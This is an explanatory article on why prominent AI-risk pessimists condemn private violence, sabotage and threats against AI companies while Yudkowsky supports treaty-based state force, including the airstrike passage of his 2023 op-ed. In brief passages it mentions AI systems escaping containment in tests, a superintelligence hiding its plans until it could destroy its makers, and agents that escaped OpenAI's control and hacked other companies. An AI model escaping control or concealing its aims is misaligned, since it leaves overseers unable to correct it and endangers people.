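# Why prominent AI-risk pessimists reject violence and sabotage

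## What is renounced, and by whom

AI-risk pessimists think that building superintelligence on the present course is likely to cause human extinction or a catastrophe of similar size. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. The best-known pessimist is the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He and nearly everyone else who argues this case in public reject private violence, meaning force against people or property by individuals or groups without legal authority. They also reject sabotage and threats against AI companies. Yet Yudkowsky asks governments to ban superintelligence by treaty, and to enforce the ban with military force if diplomacy fails. Critics call this combination incoherent, cowardly or dishonest. The dispute has involved a criminal case since April 2026, when a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the chief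 executive of OpenAI.

### Why they expect extinction

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) traces the danger to how companies make AI. Engineers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the resulting system talks like a person. Nobody decides in detail how the system will behave, and some of its behavior is unwelcome, such as breaking out of containment during a test. In most engineering, people find such faults by trial and error. Yudkowsky expects that method to fail here because some ways of controlling a weak system would stop working on a vastly smarter one. The smarter system might also conceal its plans until it could wipe out its makers, leaving nobody to learn from the first serious failure.

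Some of the pessimists think AI is very likely to wipe out humanity. In a 2023 profile, TIME reported that Yudkowsky put the chance at 99%, slightly more hopeful than the year before, when he had put the chance of survival at 0%. Lawfare, reviewing his latest book in December 2025, found his pessimism stable since 2022 and the book's central thesis unproven.

Yudkowsky's present position is the title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The claim covers any group anywhere on the planet that builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", in the wording of Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site. Because the claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, a ban has a point even for someone who sees no hope once it is built. The claim also explains why the demand is for a ban rather than a better-run project. Yudkowsky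 and Soares's institute, MIRI (2025), considered a single research project under tight international control, with all other frontier development illegal, and judged that "by far the likeliest outcome" was still that everyone dies.

Other worried people give much lower figures. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gives "maybe 20%" within a year for a broader outcome: misaligned AI has left people dead, enslaved or unable to go about life normally. The two figures measure different things and cannot be compared directly with each other or with Yudkowsky's.

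The worry extends beyond people who write about it for a living. A 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, cited in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), found that over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. Yudkowsky is unusual much more for his near-certainty than for his fear.

### The people and the groups

Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who attended neither high school nor college, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. He founded the blog LessWrong, where much of this argument takes place, in 2009. MIRI, a nonprofit whose president is Soares, spent years on the technical problem of making AI safe and now argues for stopping AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares's book reached an audience well beyond LessWrong. Yudkowsky, Soares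 and Sabien recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, shares the fear of extinction but disagrees with the campaigners over their rhetoric.

The campaign groups are younger. Goldman (2026) traces the history of both in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023 to seek a halt to the most dangerous AI development, and it now has local chapters in many places. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a separate organization. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI, which is based in San Francisco, in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI until they fell out with Elmore over tactics.

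### The puzzle

If the stakes are everyone's life, why rule anything out?

People constantly challenge the pessimists over their rejection of violence, more often with accusations than questions. In the days after the attack on Altman's home, Mowshowitz (2026) collected a page of examples from social media in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. One commenter found it silly to say that AI would kill everybody's children and then condemn violence meant to stop it. Another took the refusal as proof of cowardice, arguing that people who believed this and did nothing violent must have no real beliefs. A third argued that because Yudkowsky accepts that states might have to go to war over AI, his only remaining objection to smaller acts of violence is that they work less well.

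Critics accuse the pessimists either of being frauds who do not believe their own warnings or of being sincere and dangerous. Mowshowitz thinks the two accusations together form a trap, because they imply that a pessimist who endorses violence should be stopped and one who condemns it can be ignored.

Both accusations rest on the same argument: superintelligence will probably kill everyone, a loss that large would excuse any act that prevented it, and attacking the people who build AI would prevent it or at least help. A sincere believer would therefore attack them.

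The pessimists accept the opening premise and dispute the others. In April 2026, Yudkowsky mostly disputed the claim that attacks would help. He asks how sure a parent must be that a child has terminal cancer before starting to kill puppies. No degree of certainty is enough, because killing puppies does not cure cancer. Soares, quoted by Mowshowitz, made the same point: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Mowshowitz also rejects the premise about excuses, and says violence would be immoral even if it were effective. This moral objection would still hold if somebody found an attack that worked, while an objection based only on results would not.

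The puzzle does not depend on Yudkowsky's 99%. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people is, in expectation, 800 million deaths, more than any war in history has caused. If an expected loss on that scale obliged people to turn violent, it would oblige Hubinger at Anthropic and more than half of the researchers in the 2024 survey, but hardly anyone draws that conclusion about them. Either the critics have in mind some probability above which restraint becomes absurd, or their accusation never depended much on the number.

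### Five kinds of act

"Violence" is too coarse a word for what the pessimists accept and refuse. Their positions come apart over five kinds of act.

Yudkowsky, Soares, Mowshowitz, PauseAI and Stop AI all reject physical attacks on people who build, fund or run AI, including attacks on their homes. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the April attack and said the suspect had never been a member. Yudkowsky wrote that Altman should have to fear the ordinary force of the law, like anyone else, and should have "no fear of violence beyond that, nor fire in the night."

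Sabotage is deliberate damage to or disruption of equipment, software or research, whether or not anyone is hurt. The same people reject it, though usually as part of rejecting violence in general. Stop AI counts property damage as violence. PauseAI forbids all lawbreaking, so it doesn't need to decide whether sabotage is violence. In his essay, Yudkowsky rejects a lone attack on one datacenter in the attacker's own country while all the others keep running. Disruption that breaks nothing and injures nobody is discussed less explicitly, but his main objection, that impeding one company does not change where AI is heading, applies to it too.

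A threat is a statement, explicit or implied, meant to make someone fear an attack. In his essay, Mowshowitz rejects "the threat or implication of violence" as absolutely as violence itself. Stop AI tells users of its online forum that it will ban them for talk of violence. These rules cover threats by private individuals and groups. Yudkowsky wants governments to announce, as clearly as they can, what they will do to anyone who breaks a treaty, which is also a threat in the ordinary sense of the word.

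The leading pessimists and their organizations are united against attacks, sabotage and private threats, but not everyone who has joined them has agreed. Kirchner reportedly proposed that Stop AI abandon nonviolence, and in November 2025 callers told the police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI says it removed both of its founders that year and that its present leaders are committed to nonviolence. Mowshowitz credits "almost all" of those worried about AI with clearly opposing violence, but complains about a few whose language he thinks comes close to endorsing it.

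The groups disagree about civil disobedience, which means open, nonviolent lawbreaking in protest by people who accept arrest. Stop AI practices it, but PauseAI refuses to. Kirchner and Reichstadter had been pushing for protests that broke the law, and Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." Yudkowsky takes no side in this dispute in his April essay, because the essay is about unlawful violence.

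The clearest example of the tactic is Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old San Francisco woman who joined other activists in blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. She locked the company's doors, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). The jury at her trial did not accept that fear of AI justified breaking the law, the Israeli news site ynet reported in *הראשונה בעולם* ("First in the world", 2026). She was sentenced to 14 days in jail. The press called her the first person jailed for protesting against AI, but she was only the first to be sentenced. Reichstadter had entered San Francisco County Jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay off OpenAI's premises.

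Locking a company's door in protest differs from sabotage in how the protester behaves, although it disrupts the company's day and could be called a mild form of sabotage. Kaufmyn acted openly, caused no reported damage to research or equipment, and went to jail when the court sent her. A saboteur wants to do lasting damage and usually wants to get away.

The only kind of force Yudkowsky supports is lawful force that states use or threaten under a treaty, with rules published in advance. MIRI has drafted a treaty that would gather the expensive chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of datacenters under international supervision. In his 2023 TIME op-ed, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky asked governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike," meaning a large computing site run in defiance of such restrictions. He writes that it would be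 beneath his dignity to pretend the proposal is anything other than an invocation of force.

Mowshowitz allows the same exception, since he does not condemn violence the state needs to enforce its laws. The campaign groups have focused instead on protest and lobbying. When Altman's home was attacked, Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. She describes the aim as "democratic change through democratic means," which a person can support without endorsing airstrikes.

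Yudkowsky's critics are right that he is not a pacifist. He thinks governments should be willing to risk war over a datacenter, but that private citizens should leave it alone. These positions are consistent only if the difference between a state and an individual justifies different rules for each.

### Main statements and events, 2008 to December 2026

- October 2008: Yudkowsky publishes "Ethical Injunctions", a defence of rules that a person keeps even when their own reasoning says an exception would do good.
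- December 2012: Yudkowsky announces a LessWrong policy against posts that discuss violence toward identifiable people, even as a hypothetical.
- 1 April 2022: Yudkowsky announces "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new mission, having given up hope of making AI safe in time.
- March 2023: TIME publishes Yudkowsky's op-ed calling for a worldwide halt.
- May 2023: Meindertsma founds PauseAI.
- 2024: Kirchner and Reichstadter found Stop AI.
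- 16 September 2025: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes on sale.
- November 2025: OpenAI tells staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after reports of threats by Kirchner, who then disappears.
- 10 April 2026: A firebomb lands at Altman's San Francisco home; police arrest Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20.
- 13 April 2026: Yudkowsky posts *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* on LessWrong.
- 8 July 2026: A judge sets Moreno-Gama's preliminary hearing for 19 August, on charges that include attempted murder, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).
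- August 2026: Kaufmyn reports to jail, as Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) records.
- 16 September 2026: Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien mark the book's first anniversary with a review of the year, including AI agents that escaped OpenAI's control and hacked other companies.
- November 2026: Soares signs *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public declaration that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

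## What the 2023 TIME op-ed said and how it was read

Yudkowsky had one day to write the op-ed because the magazine wanted it while the subject was still topical, he recalls in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. The subject was an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but not Yudkowsky. In the article, which TIME published on 29 March 2023, he calls six months better than nothing but far too short, because making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take thirty years or more. People have quoted one sentence of the article against him ever since, often inaccurately.

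### The proposal in order

Yudkowsky first calls for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that turn data into an AI system, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If the United States started the policy, he writes, China would need to see that the Americans wanted to stop a technology that would kill everyone in both countries, rather than gain an advantage. He would consider one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and stopped before it could talk or plan. He would drop this exception if it complicated matters.

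He also wants governments to shut down the existing large GPU clusters, which are datacenter groupings of the specialized chips companies use to train AI. Governments would set a legal limit on how much computing power anyone may use to train a system. They would lower it over the years because researchers keep finding more efficient training methods, which would let developers build more capable systems each year under a fixed limit. To keep the banned work from moving abroad, countries would immediately make agreements with one another and track every GPU sold.

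He brings up force only at this point. If intelligence services discover "a country outside the agreement" building a GPU cluster, he writes, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

The country in this example has not signed the agreement, so it breaks no promise by building the cluster. The airstrike would impose the moratorium on an outsider, which goes further than enforcing a treaty against a member who cheats. Yudkowsky also lists no steps between the discovery and the strike. "Be willing" implies that a government would try other things first, but the op-ed does not mention sanctions or a last round of talks with the offender. His later writing added the condition that diplomacy must have failed.

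### The sentence about nuclear exchange

The other disputed passage is in the op-ed's next paragraph. Yudkowsky asks governments to make clear in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange." He also says allied nuclear countries should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that is necessary to make large training runs less likely.

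He ranks superintelligence as the worse danger because he expects it to kill everyone, whereas a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Being willing to destroy a datacenter by airstrike means accepting some risk of nuclear war, since a country with nuclear weapons might use them in response.

Yudkowsky does not ask anyone to fire a nuclear weapon in the op-ed. The only means of attack he names is an airstrike, which in ordinary usage means aircraft or missiles with conventional explosives. But he never writes the word "conventional" or says who would start the nuclear exchange, and those were the two points that a hurried reader who didn't know his views was most likely to get wrong.

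### "Bombing datacenters" and "nuking datacenters"

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky complains that some accelerationists, people who want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most limits on it, have attributed to him the phrases "bombing datacenters" and "nuking datacenters", neither of which he wrote. The table compares them with his own words.

| Wording | Who acts | Under what agreement | After what | With what |
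|---|---|---|---|---|
| "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" | Governments | An international moratorium on large training runs | A country outside the agreement starts building a GPU cluster | An airstrike |
| "bombing datacenters" | Anyone | None | Nothing in particular | Bombs |
| "nuking datacenters" | A nuclear power, by implication | None | Nothing in particular | Nuclear weapons |

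"Bombing datacenters" accurately describes the physical act, an airstrike on a building. Someone who already knows about the moratorium could use the phrase as shorthand in an argument about foreign policy without misleading anyone. But a listener who has never heard of the moratorium could take it to mean an attack by terrorists as easily as one by an air force. The phrase also omits the word "rogue", so it covers every datacenter, including the thousands that have nothing to do with training AI.

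"Nuking datacenters" at least implies that a state is acting, since private groups do not have nuclear weapons, but it gets the weapon wrong. It presents a man who would risk another country's nuclear retaliation as someone who would use nuclear weapons first.

Yudkowsky reports that when he objects to the misquotation, people tell him that he pretty much said it and that the difference doesn't matter. He answers that nobody would bother to lie about a difference that didn't matter. His answer assumes that whoever shortened the sentence meant to deceive. Some of them probably did, but others shortened it to fit a headline.

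### The press

Futurism, a technology news site, quoted the airstrike sentence correctly, including the words about a country outside the agreement. But it also said Yudkowsky wanted AI shut down "by any means necessary", a phrase he had not used and that covers much more than an airstrike by a government. The page's web address contains the words "bomb datacenters". The article was not hostile, and it ended by suggesting that somebody who had spent his life on the subject might be worth hearing. The loose paraphrase was therefore also being spread by people with no evident wish to discredit him.

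Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* went further, saying in its second paragraph that Yudkowsky wants the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology." The op-ed passage it quotes a few paragraphs later contains no such threat. The headline is closer to the op-ed, because Yudkowsky does consider extinction by AI worse than nuclear war and would accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid extinction.

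Vice also imagined the United States and China bombing each other's datacenters. It argued that since the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon, it could expect China to react at least as strongly to an attack on Chinese soil, and that Americans would respond to a strike on San Antonio with everything they had. In the op-ed, Yudkowsky wants to include China in the moratorium from the start, so a strike by either country on the other would mean the plan had already failed. But Vice had found a real gap, because Yudkowsky does not explain what should happen if either country refuses to join.

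The rest of Vice's case does not depend on misreading Yudkowsky. Vice argued that nuclear weapons exist and everyone knows what they do, whereas superintelligence might arrive in six months, in six years or never. It accused Yudkowsky of inventing a monster and demanding that world leaders share his fear of it. Someone who rejects his premise will find the proposal appalling even when it is quoted accurately.

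### Andreessen's use of it

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), his reply to people frightened of AI, on 6 June 2023. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, described it as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen borrows two labels from the history of alcohol prohibition in America. "Baptists" are reformers who sincerely believe that society needs protecting, and "Bootleggers" are opportunists who expect to make money from the new rules. He counts believers in extinction by AI among the Baptists.

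Andreessen writes that these believers argue for restrictions that run "all the way up to military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war." The passage links to Yudkowsky's op-ed and to a blog post whose web address refers to "lunatics" willing to *risk* a global nuclear war. Andreessen's sentence instead presents nuclear war as something they argue for.

Andreessen at first keeps the word "military", so a reader can still tell that governments would do the bombing. In the next paragraph he drops it and writes that the believers' position "is already calling for physical violence". He gives this as a reason to question their motives, which he says he would normally avoid doing. One of his explanations is that the fear of AI has turned into a cult, so he is now treating a proposal for government military action as a symptom of one. He mentions the Manson Family and the Peoples Temple, and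 warns that cults have trouble keeping clear of "the line that ultimately leads to violence and death."

Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of the essay, had little sympathy for Yudkowsky and called him "about as out-there as you can get." But he objected that Andreessen presented this extreme as the position of AI's critics in general. That complaint seems fair, since most of the people who signed the six-month letter had never called for airstrikes.

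Andreessen was right that the policy could kill many people, and Yudkowsky had publicly admitted this two months earlier. Whether advocating the policy amounts to "calling for physical violence" depends on whether force used by states under announced rules is the kind of violence at issue.

### The charge of nuclear brinkmanship

A more careful critic wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, many of whom take the danger from AI seriously. The critic quoted the whole passage and took it, roughly correctly, to mean threatening to bomb datacenters in nuclear-armed countries, but offered to correct the post if Yudkowsky had meant something else. The critic allowed that the proposal might make sense for someone who thought doom nearly certain, and addressed the argument to the many forum readers who didn't.

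The post describes the reverse situation, in which Xi Jinping becomes convinced that AI threatens everyone and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance of American compliance below 1%, arguing that giving in would invite more ultimatums and that the government would be more likely to speed up its AI research and hide its datacenters. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down or start a war, and neither would reduce the danger from AI.

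The comparison is unfair to the op-ed in one respect, because Yudkowsky proposes a coalition and Xi in this story acts alone. The critic anticipated this objection and argued that a coalition facing a nuclear-armed country that refuses to join is in the same position as Xi. The critic added that governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war would also be frightened enough to try sanctions, cut off the holdout's supply of chips or spend trillions on making AI safe. The critic also raised a moral objection, using Uganda as an example. If Uganda built an AI to find cures for a disease at home, outsiders with whom it had no treaty would order it to stop and then bomb it.

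The critic also argues that if a dangerous AI already existed and was hiding, it could provoke a war by spreading false evidence of a secret datacenter inside Russia and waiting for the coalition to act. False claims about weapons of mass destruction similarly preceded the invasion of Iraq.

Several forum users replied that Yudkowsky had merely described how a treaty gets enforced. Others answered that most treaties have no military enforcement, and that attacking a country that never signed is not enforcement. The second group had read the op-ed more closely. "Brinkmanship" means pushing a confrontation towards war in the hope that the other side gives way. It is a reasonable word for announcing a willingness to risk nuclear exchange, and it doesn't imply that anyone intends to fire first. Some users went on to speak of "nuclear blackmail", with China threatening to nuke America over OpenAI,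 but this replaced the airstrikes in the op-ed with nuclear strikes.

### Yudkowsky's clarifications

Yudkowsky answered his critics on Twitter on 30 and 31 March 2023, and reprints of the TIME article now include the posts as addenda. On the first day he defended having mentioned force at all. He credited George Orwell and the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein with teaching him that a decent political writer admits the bloodshed a policy will cause. He said a treaty that works may require "sanctions that will starve families, or a shooting war that kills people outright," and invited opponents to argue that his treaty isn't worth those deaths. He resented that they called the treaty violence because he had been frank about the deaths, and warned that this "may even encourage actual terrorism."

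The next day he wrote that he had not proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign, and that he supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The risk he had in mind was that a country would respond with nuclear weapons after a conventional attack destroyed one of its datacenters. This is the best reading of the op-ed because it fits the word "airstrike" and explains why the two disputed passages are next to each other, and no sentence in the article contradicts it.

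Yudkowsky overstated how obvious his meaning was. In the same posts, he wrote that he would expect it to be clear to anyone who hadn't "been lied-to about what it says." A LessWrong user who reposted the clarifications doubted this, because some readers of that site, who were not hostile to him, seemed to have concluded on their own that the op-ed called for nuclear strikes. To make his meaning explicit, Yudkowsky had to add in square brackets that the other country would start the nuclear exchange.

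Yudkowsky's clarification of 31 March is more alarming than the op-ed on one point. The op-ed mentions "some risk" of nuclear exchange. In the clarification, he imagined Russia insisting on building a large GPU cluster that Britain, the United States and China believed might annihilate humanity. He argued that the three would not think it in their interest to let Russia proceed, even if they were certain that it would answer a strike with nuclear weapons. He frames this as a prediction of how governments with such beliefs would behave, and uses it to argue that they should announce their intentions early. Still, for a critic of the strongest version of his view, this post is a better text to quote than the phrase "nuking datacenters".

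He also conceded that agreements such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty generally bind only the countries that sign them, and that declaring an intention to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He therefore can't be defended as only describing ordinary treaty enforcement. He cited Israel's 1981 destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan. He wrote "I expect that we all die" and described the proposal as a last resort that humanity probably didn't have.

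Three years later, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he explained more fully why he had been explicit about the use of force. He wanted readers to know that this treaty could not exist only on paper, as some do. He also expected that if he didn't mention enforcement, critics would call him too naive to realize that somebody might have to enforce "his pretty treaty." His most important reason was that governments, he argues, stumble into wars when one side fails to understand what will make the other side fight. Hitler took Britain's polite warnings over Poland for weakness, for example, and Saddam Hussein misjudged how the world would react to the invasion of Kuwait.

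A commenter disputed the story about Hitler, saying that he relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had persuaded him that the British were bluffing. If so, plainer language might not have helped, since a plain threat can also be a bluff. Yudkowsky's remedy works only if the country receiving the warning believes it.

Yudkowsky's 2026 essay adds qualifications that the op-ed lacks. His example is now North Korea, which he says has about fifty nuclear bombs. If it steals chips and builds a datacenter that nobody can inspect, he says, diplomats should first tell it that it is terrifying both the United States and China, and that they will destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons if it does not shut it down. They should launch missiles only if that fails. He doubts that North Korea would then use its nuclear bombs, because it would not survive the retaliation, but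 he would not let fear of them decide whether to strike.

### The interview remark he took back

The nuclear version of the misquotation has a partial source that predates the op-ed. In February 2023, Yudkowsky gave an interview to Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, for the episode *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. A host asked why countries could not simply agree to be careful with AI, as they had so far been with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky thought AI was much harder to control, and wondered what a world that had succeeded would look like. He asked how anyone would get to the point where the United States and China had signed a treaty under which they "would both use nuclear weapons against Russia" if Russia built too large a GPU cluster.

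He asked this in despair, to show how far away such a world was, and the host then called it a topic of despair. But the treaty he described was part of the world in which humanity wins, and it plainly involved using nuclear weapons first.

After the op-ed appeared, someone reminded Yudkowsky of the remark, and he replied that he had forgotten making it. He explained that he had been speaking off the cuff and trying to picture the end state of a world that had survived, not endorsing a policy for getting there. He had thought any such policy hopeless at the time. He granted that the remark was easy to misunderstand and a bad thing to say, and wrote, "I recant and apologize for that phrasing and example."

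The podcast remark cannot change the meaning of the article Yudkowsky wrote a month later, which refers to an airstrike. It does weaken his complaint about the "nuking datacenters" quotation, which he called a fabrication in 2026 without mentioning the podcast. A commenter mentioned the remark in the comments on that essay, and added the retraction after another user objected to its absence. Yudkowsky never said "nuking datacenters" and has never proposed it as a policy. But someone who heard him describe a treaty to use nuclear weapons against Russia in February 2023, and then read in March about running some risk of nuclear exchange, could have combined the two by honest mistake.

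## The difference between a state's force and an individual's

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky recalls reading as a child a passage by the American humorist P. J. O'Rourke that describes all taxation as robbery at gunpoint. The government fines people who don't pay their taxes, jails those who don't pay the fine, and shoots those who try to escape from jail. Yudkowsky first took from this the libertarian lesson that government is violence. He still thinks that law rests on force, but he now separates force that people can foresee and avoid from force that they can't. He thinks the difference matters even if philosophers from the school of thought he once followed dismiss it.

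### The tax example

Yudkowsky calls the force used by a well-run state predictable and avoidable, and adds that lawmakers intend people to predict and avoid it. A taxpayer can find out what she owes, pay it, and know that nobody will shoot her. A bandit also takes money with a gun, but his victim can't look up the amount in advance, and paying him doesn't protect the victim from other bandits.

Yudkowsky wants force to come from few sources, which for an American are the country, state, county and city. He thinks even a fairly dull person can learn what those four require, but nobody can learn the private rules of everyone who might feel entitled to use a gun. He grants that a bullet makes the same hole whether or not the shooter wears a uniform, but with a uniform, people know whose rules they have to follow.

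Yudkowsky does not claim that predictable force is always just. A peasant who must hand over two thirds of his harvest lives under a bad law, but he can at least keep the soldiers away by complying. Yudkowsky is also describing a "high-functioning ideal state", which he says many actual countries are not.

This is why he wants Altman to fear the law and nothing else. One new rule, binding on everyone on Earth, would forbid building superintelligence. Altman would know the rule, and if he obeyed it, he would be safe from the people enforcing it. By contrast, no authority had told him what he must do to avoid the firebomb in April 2026, and even if he had resigned the day before, the next attacker might have had a different complaint.

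A private group could try to meet Yudkowsky's standard by announcing exactly which AI work it would attack. Its targets could then avoid violence by stopping that work, so predictability alone doesn't separate the group from a government. The difference is that a government's force comes from one of only a few sources. If one group may enforce its own rule because it is sure of itself, so may any other group that is equally sure. Another group might be convinced that delaying AI causes deaths by delaying cures, and a researcher could not obey both that group and one that demands the work stop.

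### What legal theory adds

Yudkowsky's phrase "state monopoly on violence" goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber defined a state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. People may still use force where the state permits it, for example to fight off a mugger. By "legitimate" Weber meant that people accept the state's claim, whether from habit, devotion to a leader or belief in its laws, not that they are right to accept it. A state can therefore fit his definition while treating its people monstrously.

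The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller worked out in more detail what makes law possible to follow. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. Rex decides cases without general rules, keeps his rules secret, applies them to past conduct, and writes them so badly that nobody understands them. He also issues rules that contradict one another, demands the impossible, changes the rules too often, and ignores them when he judges cases. Each failing makes it harder for Rex's subjects to stay out of trouble by obeying him.

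A law that said only "do not build superintelligence" would be unclear and could fail, because nobody knows where superintelligence begins in a series of ever more capable systems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares instead propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024 without international monitoring. They admit that nobody can calculate the dangerous number and that they have set theirs low to be safe, but a limit of eight chips is clear.

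People would find it harder to be sure they were obeying other parts of their program. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to outlaw publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques, and a mathematician might not be able to tell whether a new result counts. The computing limit in the 2023 op-ed would fall over the years, so a training run that was legal one year might be a crime the next. Governments could announce each reduction well ahead, but companies would still find a falling limit harder to plan around than a fixed one.

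Legal theorists disagree about how much moral credit a state earns by making its rules easy to follow. Fuller thought it earned some, because a ruler who keeps to announced rules treats subjects as people capable of deciding how to act. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave it less credit. In *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977), he compared law that can guide conduct to a sharp knife, which cuts well whatever its owner's purpose. He thought that a state practicing racial segregation and religious persecution could, in principle, conform to the rule of law better than Western democracies do.

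Yudkowsky's example of the overtaxed peasant puts him closer to Raz. People living under a harsh but reliable law have less to fear from day to day than people living among bandits, and they can make plans. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't make the law good. If Yudkowsky is wrong about superintelligence, even a clear and fairly enforced ban would deprive people of whatever good the forbidden systems would have done.

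### Private and state force in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares had already treated private and state force differently in their book, though with less theory. They tell ordinary readers to vote, write to their representatives and join protest marches, which they expect to help more if "large and lawful". In a footnote, they caution even desperate readers against "acts of violence or destruction". They think such acts don't work and that unlawful behavior makes it harder to build an international coalition.

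They give the same reason in *Are you saying we should panic?*, a page of the book's online supplement. They say that they aren't "hardline pacifists" and that some things are worth risking lives for, but that this is very different from thinking "violent mayhem" is a sensible response to AI. They add that any reader who calculates that attacks would help should probably stop calculating consequences and follow fixed moral rules.

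They go much further with governments. In the book they imagine that the United States, Britain, China and Russia take the danger seriously and that another nuclear power starts building a datacenter to push AI further. As in Yudkowsky's later North Korean example, the worried governments warn the holdout before they strike. Here they also invite it to join the treaty on the same terms as everyone else, and they threaten "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes" rather than missiles alone.

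Yudkowsky and Soares would accept sabotage of a datacenter by a government but reject it by private individuals. Although the damage could be identical, the country that owns the datacenter would have been warned by the government, would know who was going to act, and could prevent the attack by letting in inspectors. If a government acted in secret and without warning, its target would have hardly more chance to avoid the damage than a private saboteur's victim.

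In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would accept "even war" if a country chose to escalate. They cite as a precedent the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025. The strike shows that governments already use force in this way, but it doesn't settle whether they should.

One passage in the book is hard to reconcile with the 2026 essay. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the warning to the holdout country must be "not a threat to force compliance", since the governments giving it would be acting out of terror for their own lives and their children's. But a warning meant to stop a country from building a datacenter is a threat, however frightened those governments are. In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky asks for this kind of conditional force, which its targets can avoid by complying.

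The choice of justification matters because private people can also claim self-defense. If fear for its citizens' children entitles Britain to wreck a datacenter, a frightened parent may ask why he isn't entitled to do the same. Most legal systems let a private person use force only against an imminent attack, and only as much as is needed to stop it. Damaging one company's machines wouldn't stop what the parent fears, because the others would keep running. This argument against private attacks works only if they really are futile. The argument from law doesn't need that assumption, because it rests on who has authority to enforce a rule that everyone has had a chance to learn.

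The book also says that if everybody believed a quarter of what its authors believe, people would go out and shut down the datacenters, with soldiers and police "walking right alongside moms and dads." The people in this scene don't wait for a law, but the authors are imagining a country that already agrees, where a law would presumably follow within days. Elsewhere in the chapter they ask only for lawful action. Still, the scene is odd given the footnote against destruction a few pages away.

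They are franker than many campaigners about the dangers of what they want. They call the creation of any new authority "morally hazardous and subject to potential abuses," and say the Allied governments misused some of their emergency powers in the Second World War, though they think the Allies were right to take those powers.

### The libertarian objection

Libertarians had much the same argument about the economist Friedrich Hayek in the early 1960s. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek argued that when a government coerces people only under general rules known in advance, they can plan around those rules much as they plan around the laws of nature. In his view, someone who knows what will be punished, and can avoid doing it, need never be coerced.

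Ronald Hamowy, a student of Hayek's, objected in *Hayek's Concept of Freedom* that, by Hayek's reasoning, gangsters who attack anyone entering a certain neighborhood coerce nobody, as long as everyone knows about the attacks and can stay out. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2012), judged that Hamowy "runs circles around his mentor's concept of coercion." In a text republished by Mises Daily, the anarchist economist Murray Rothbard defined coercion as the invasive use or threat of physical violence against someone's person or just property. By that definition, fair warning makes no difference, and a tax collector coerces people just as a bandit does.

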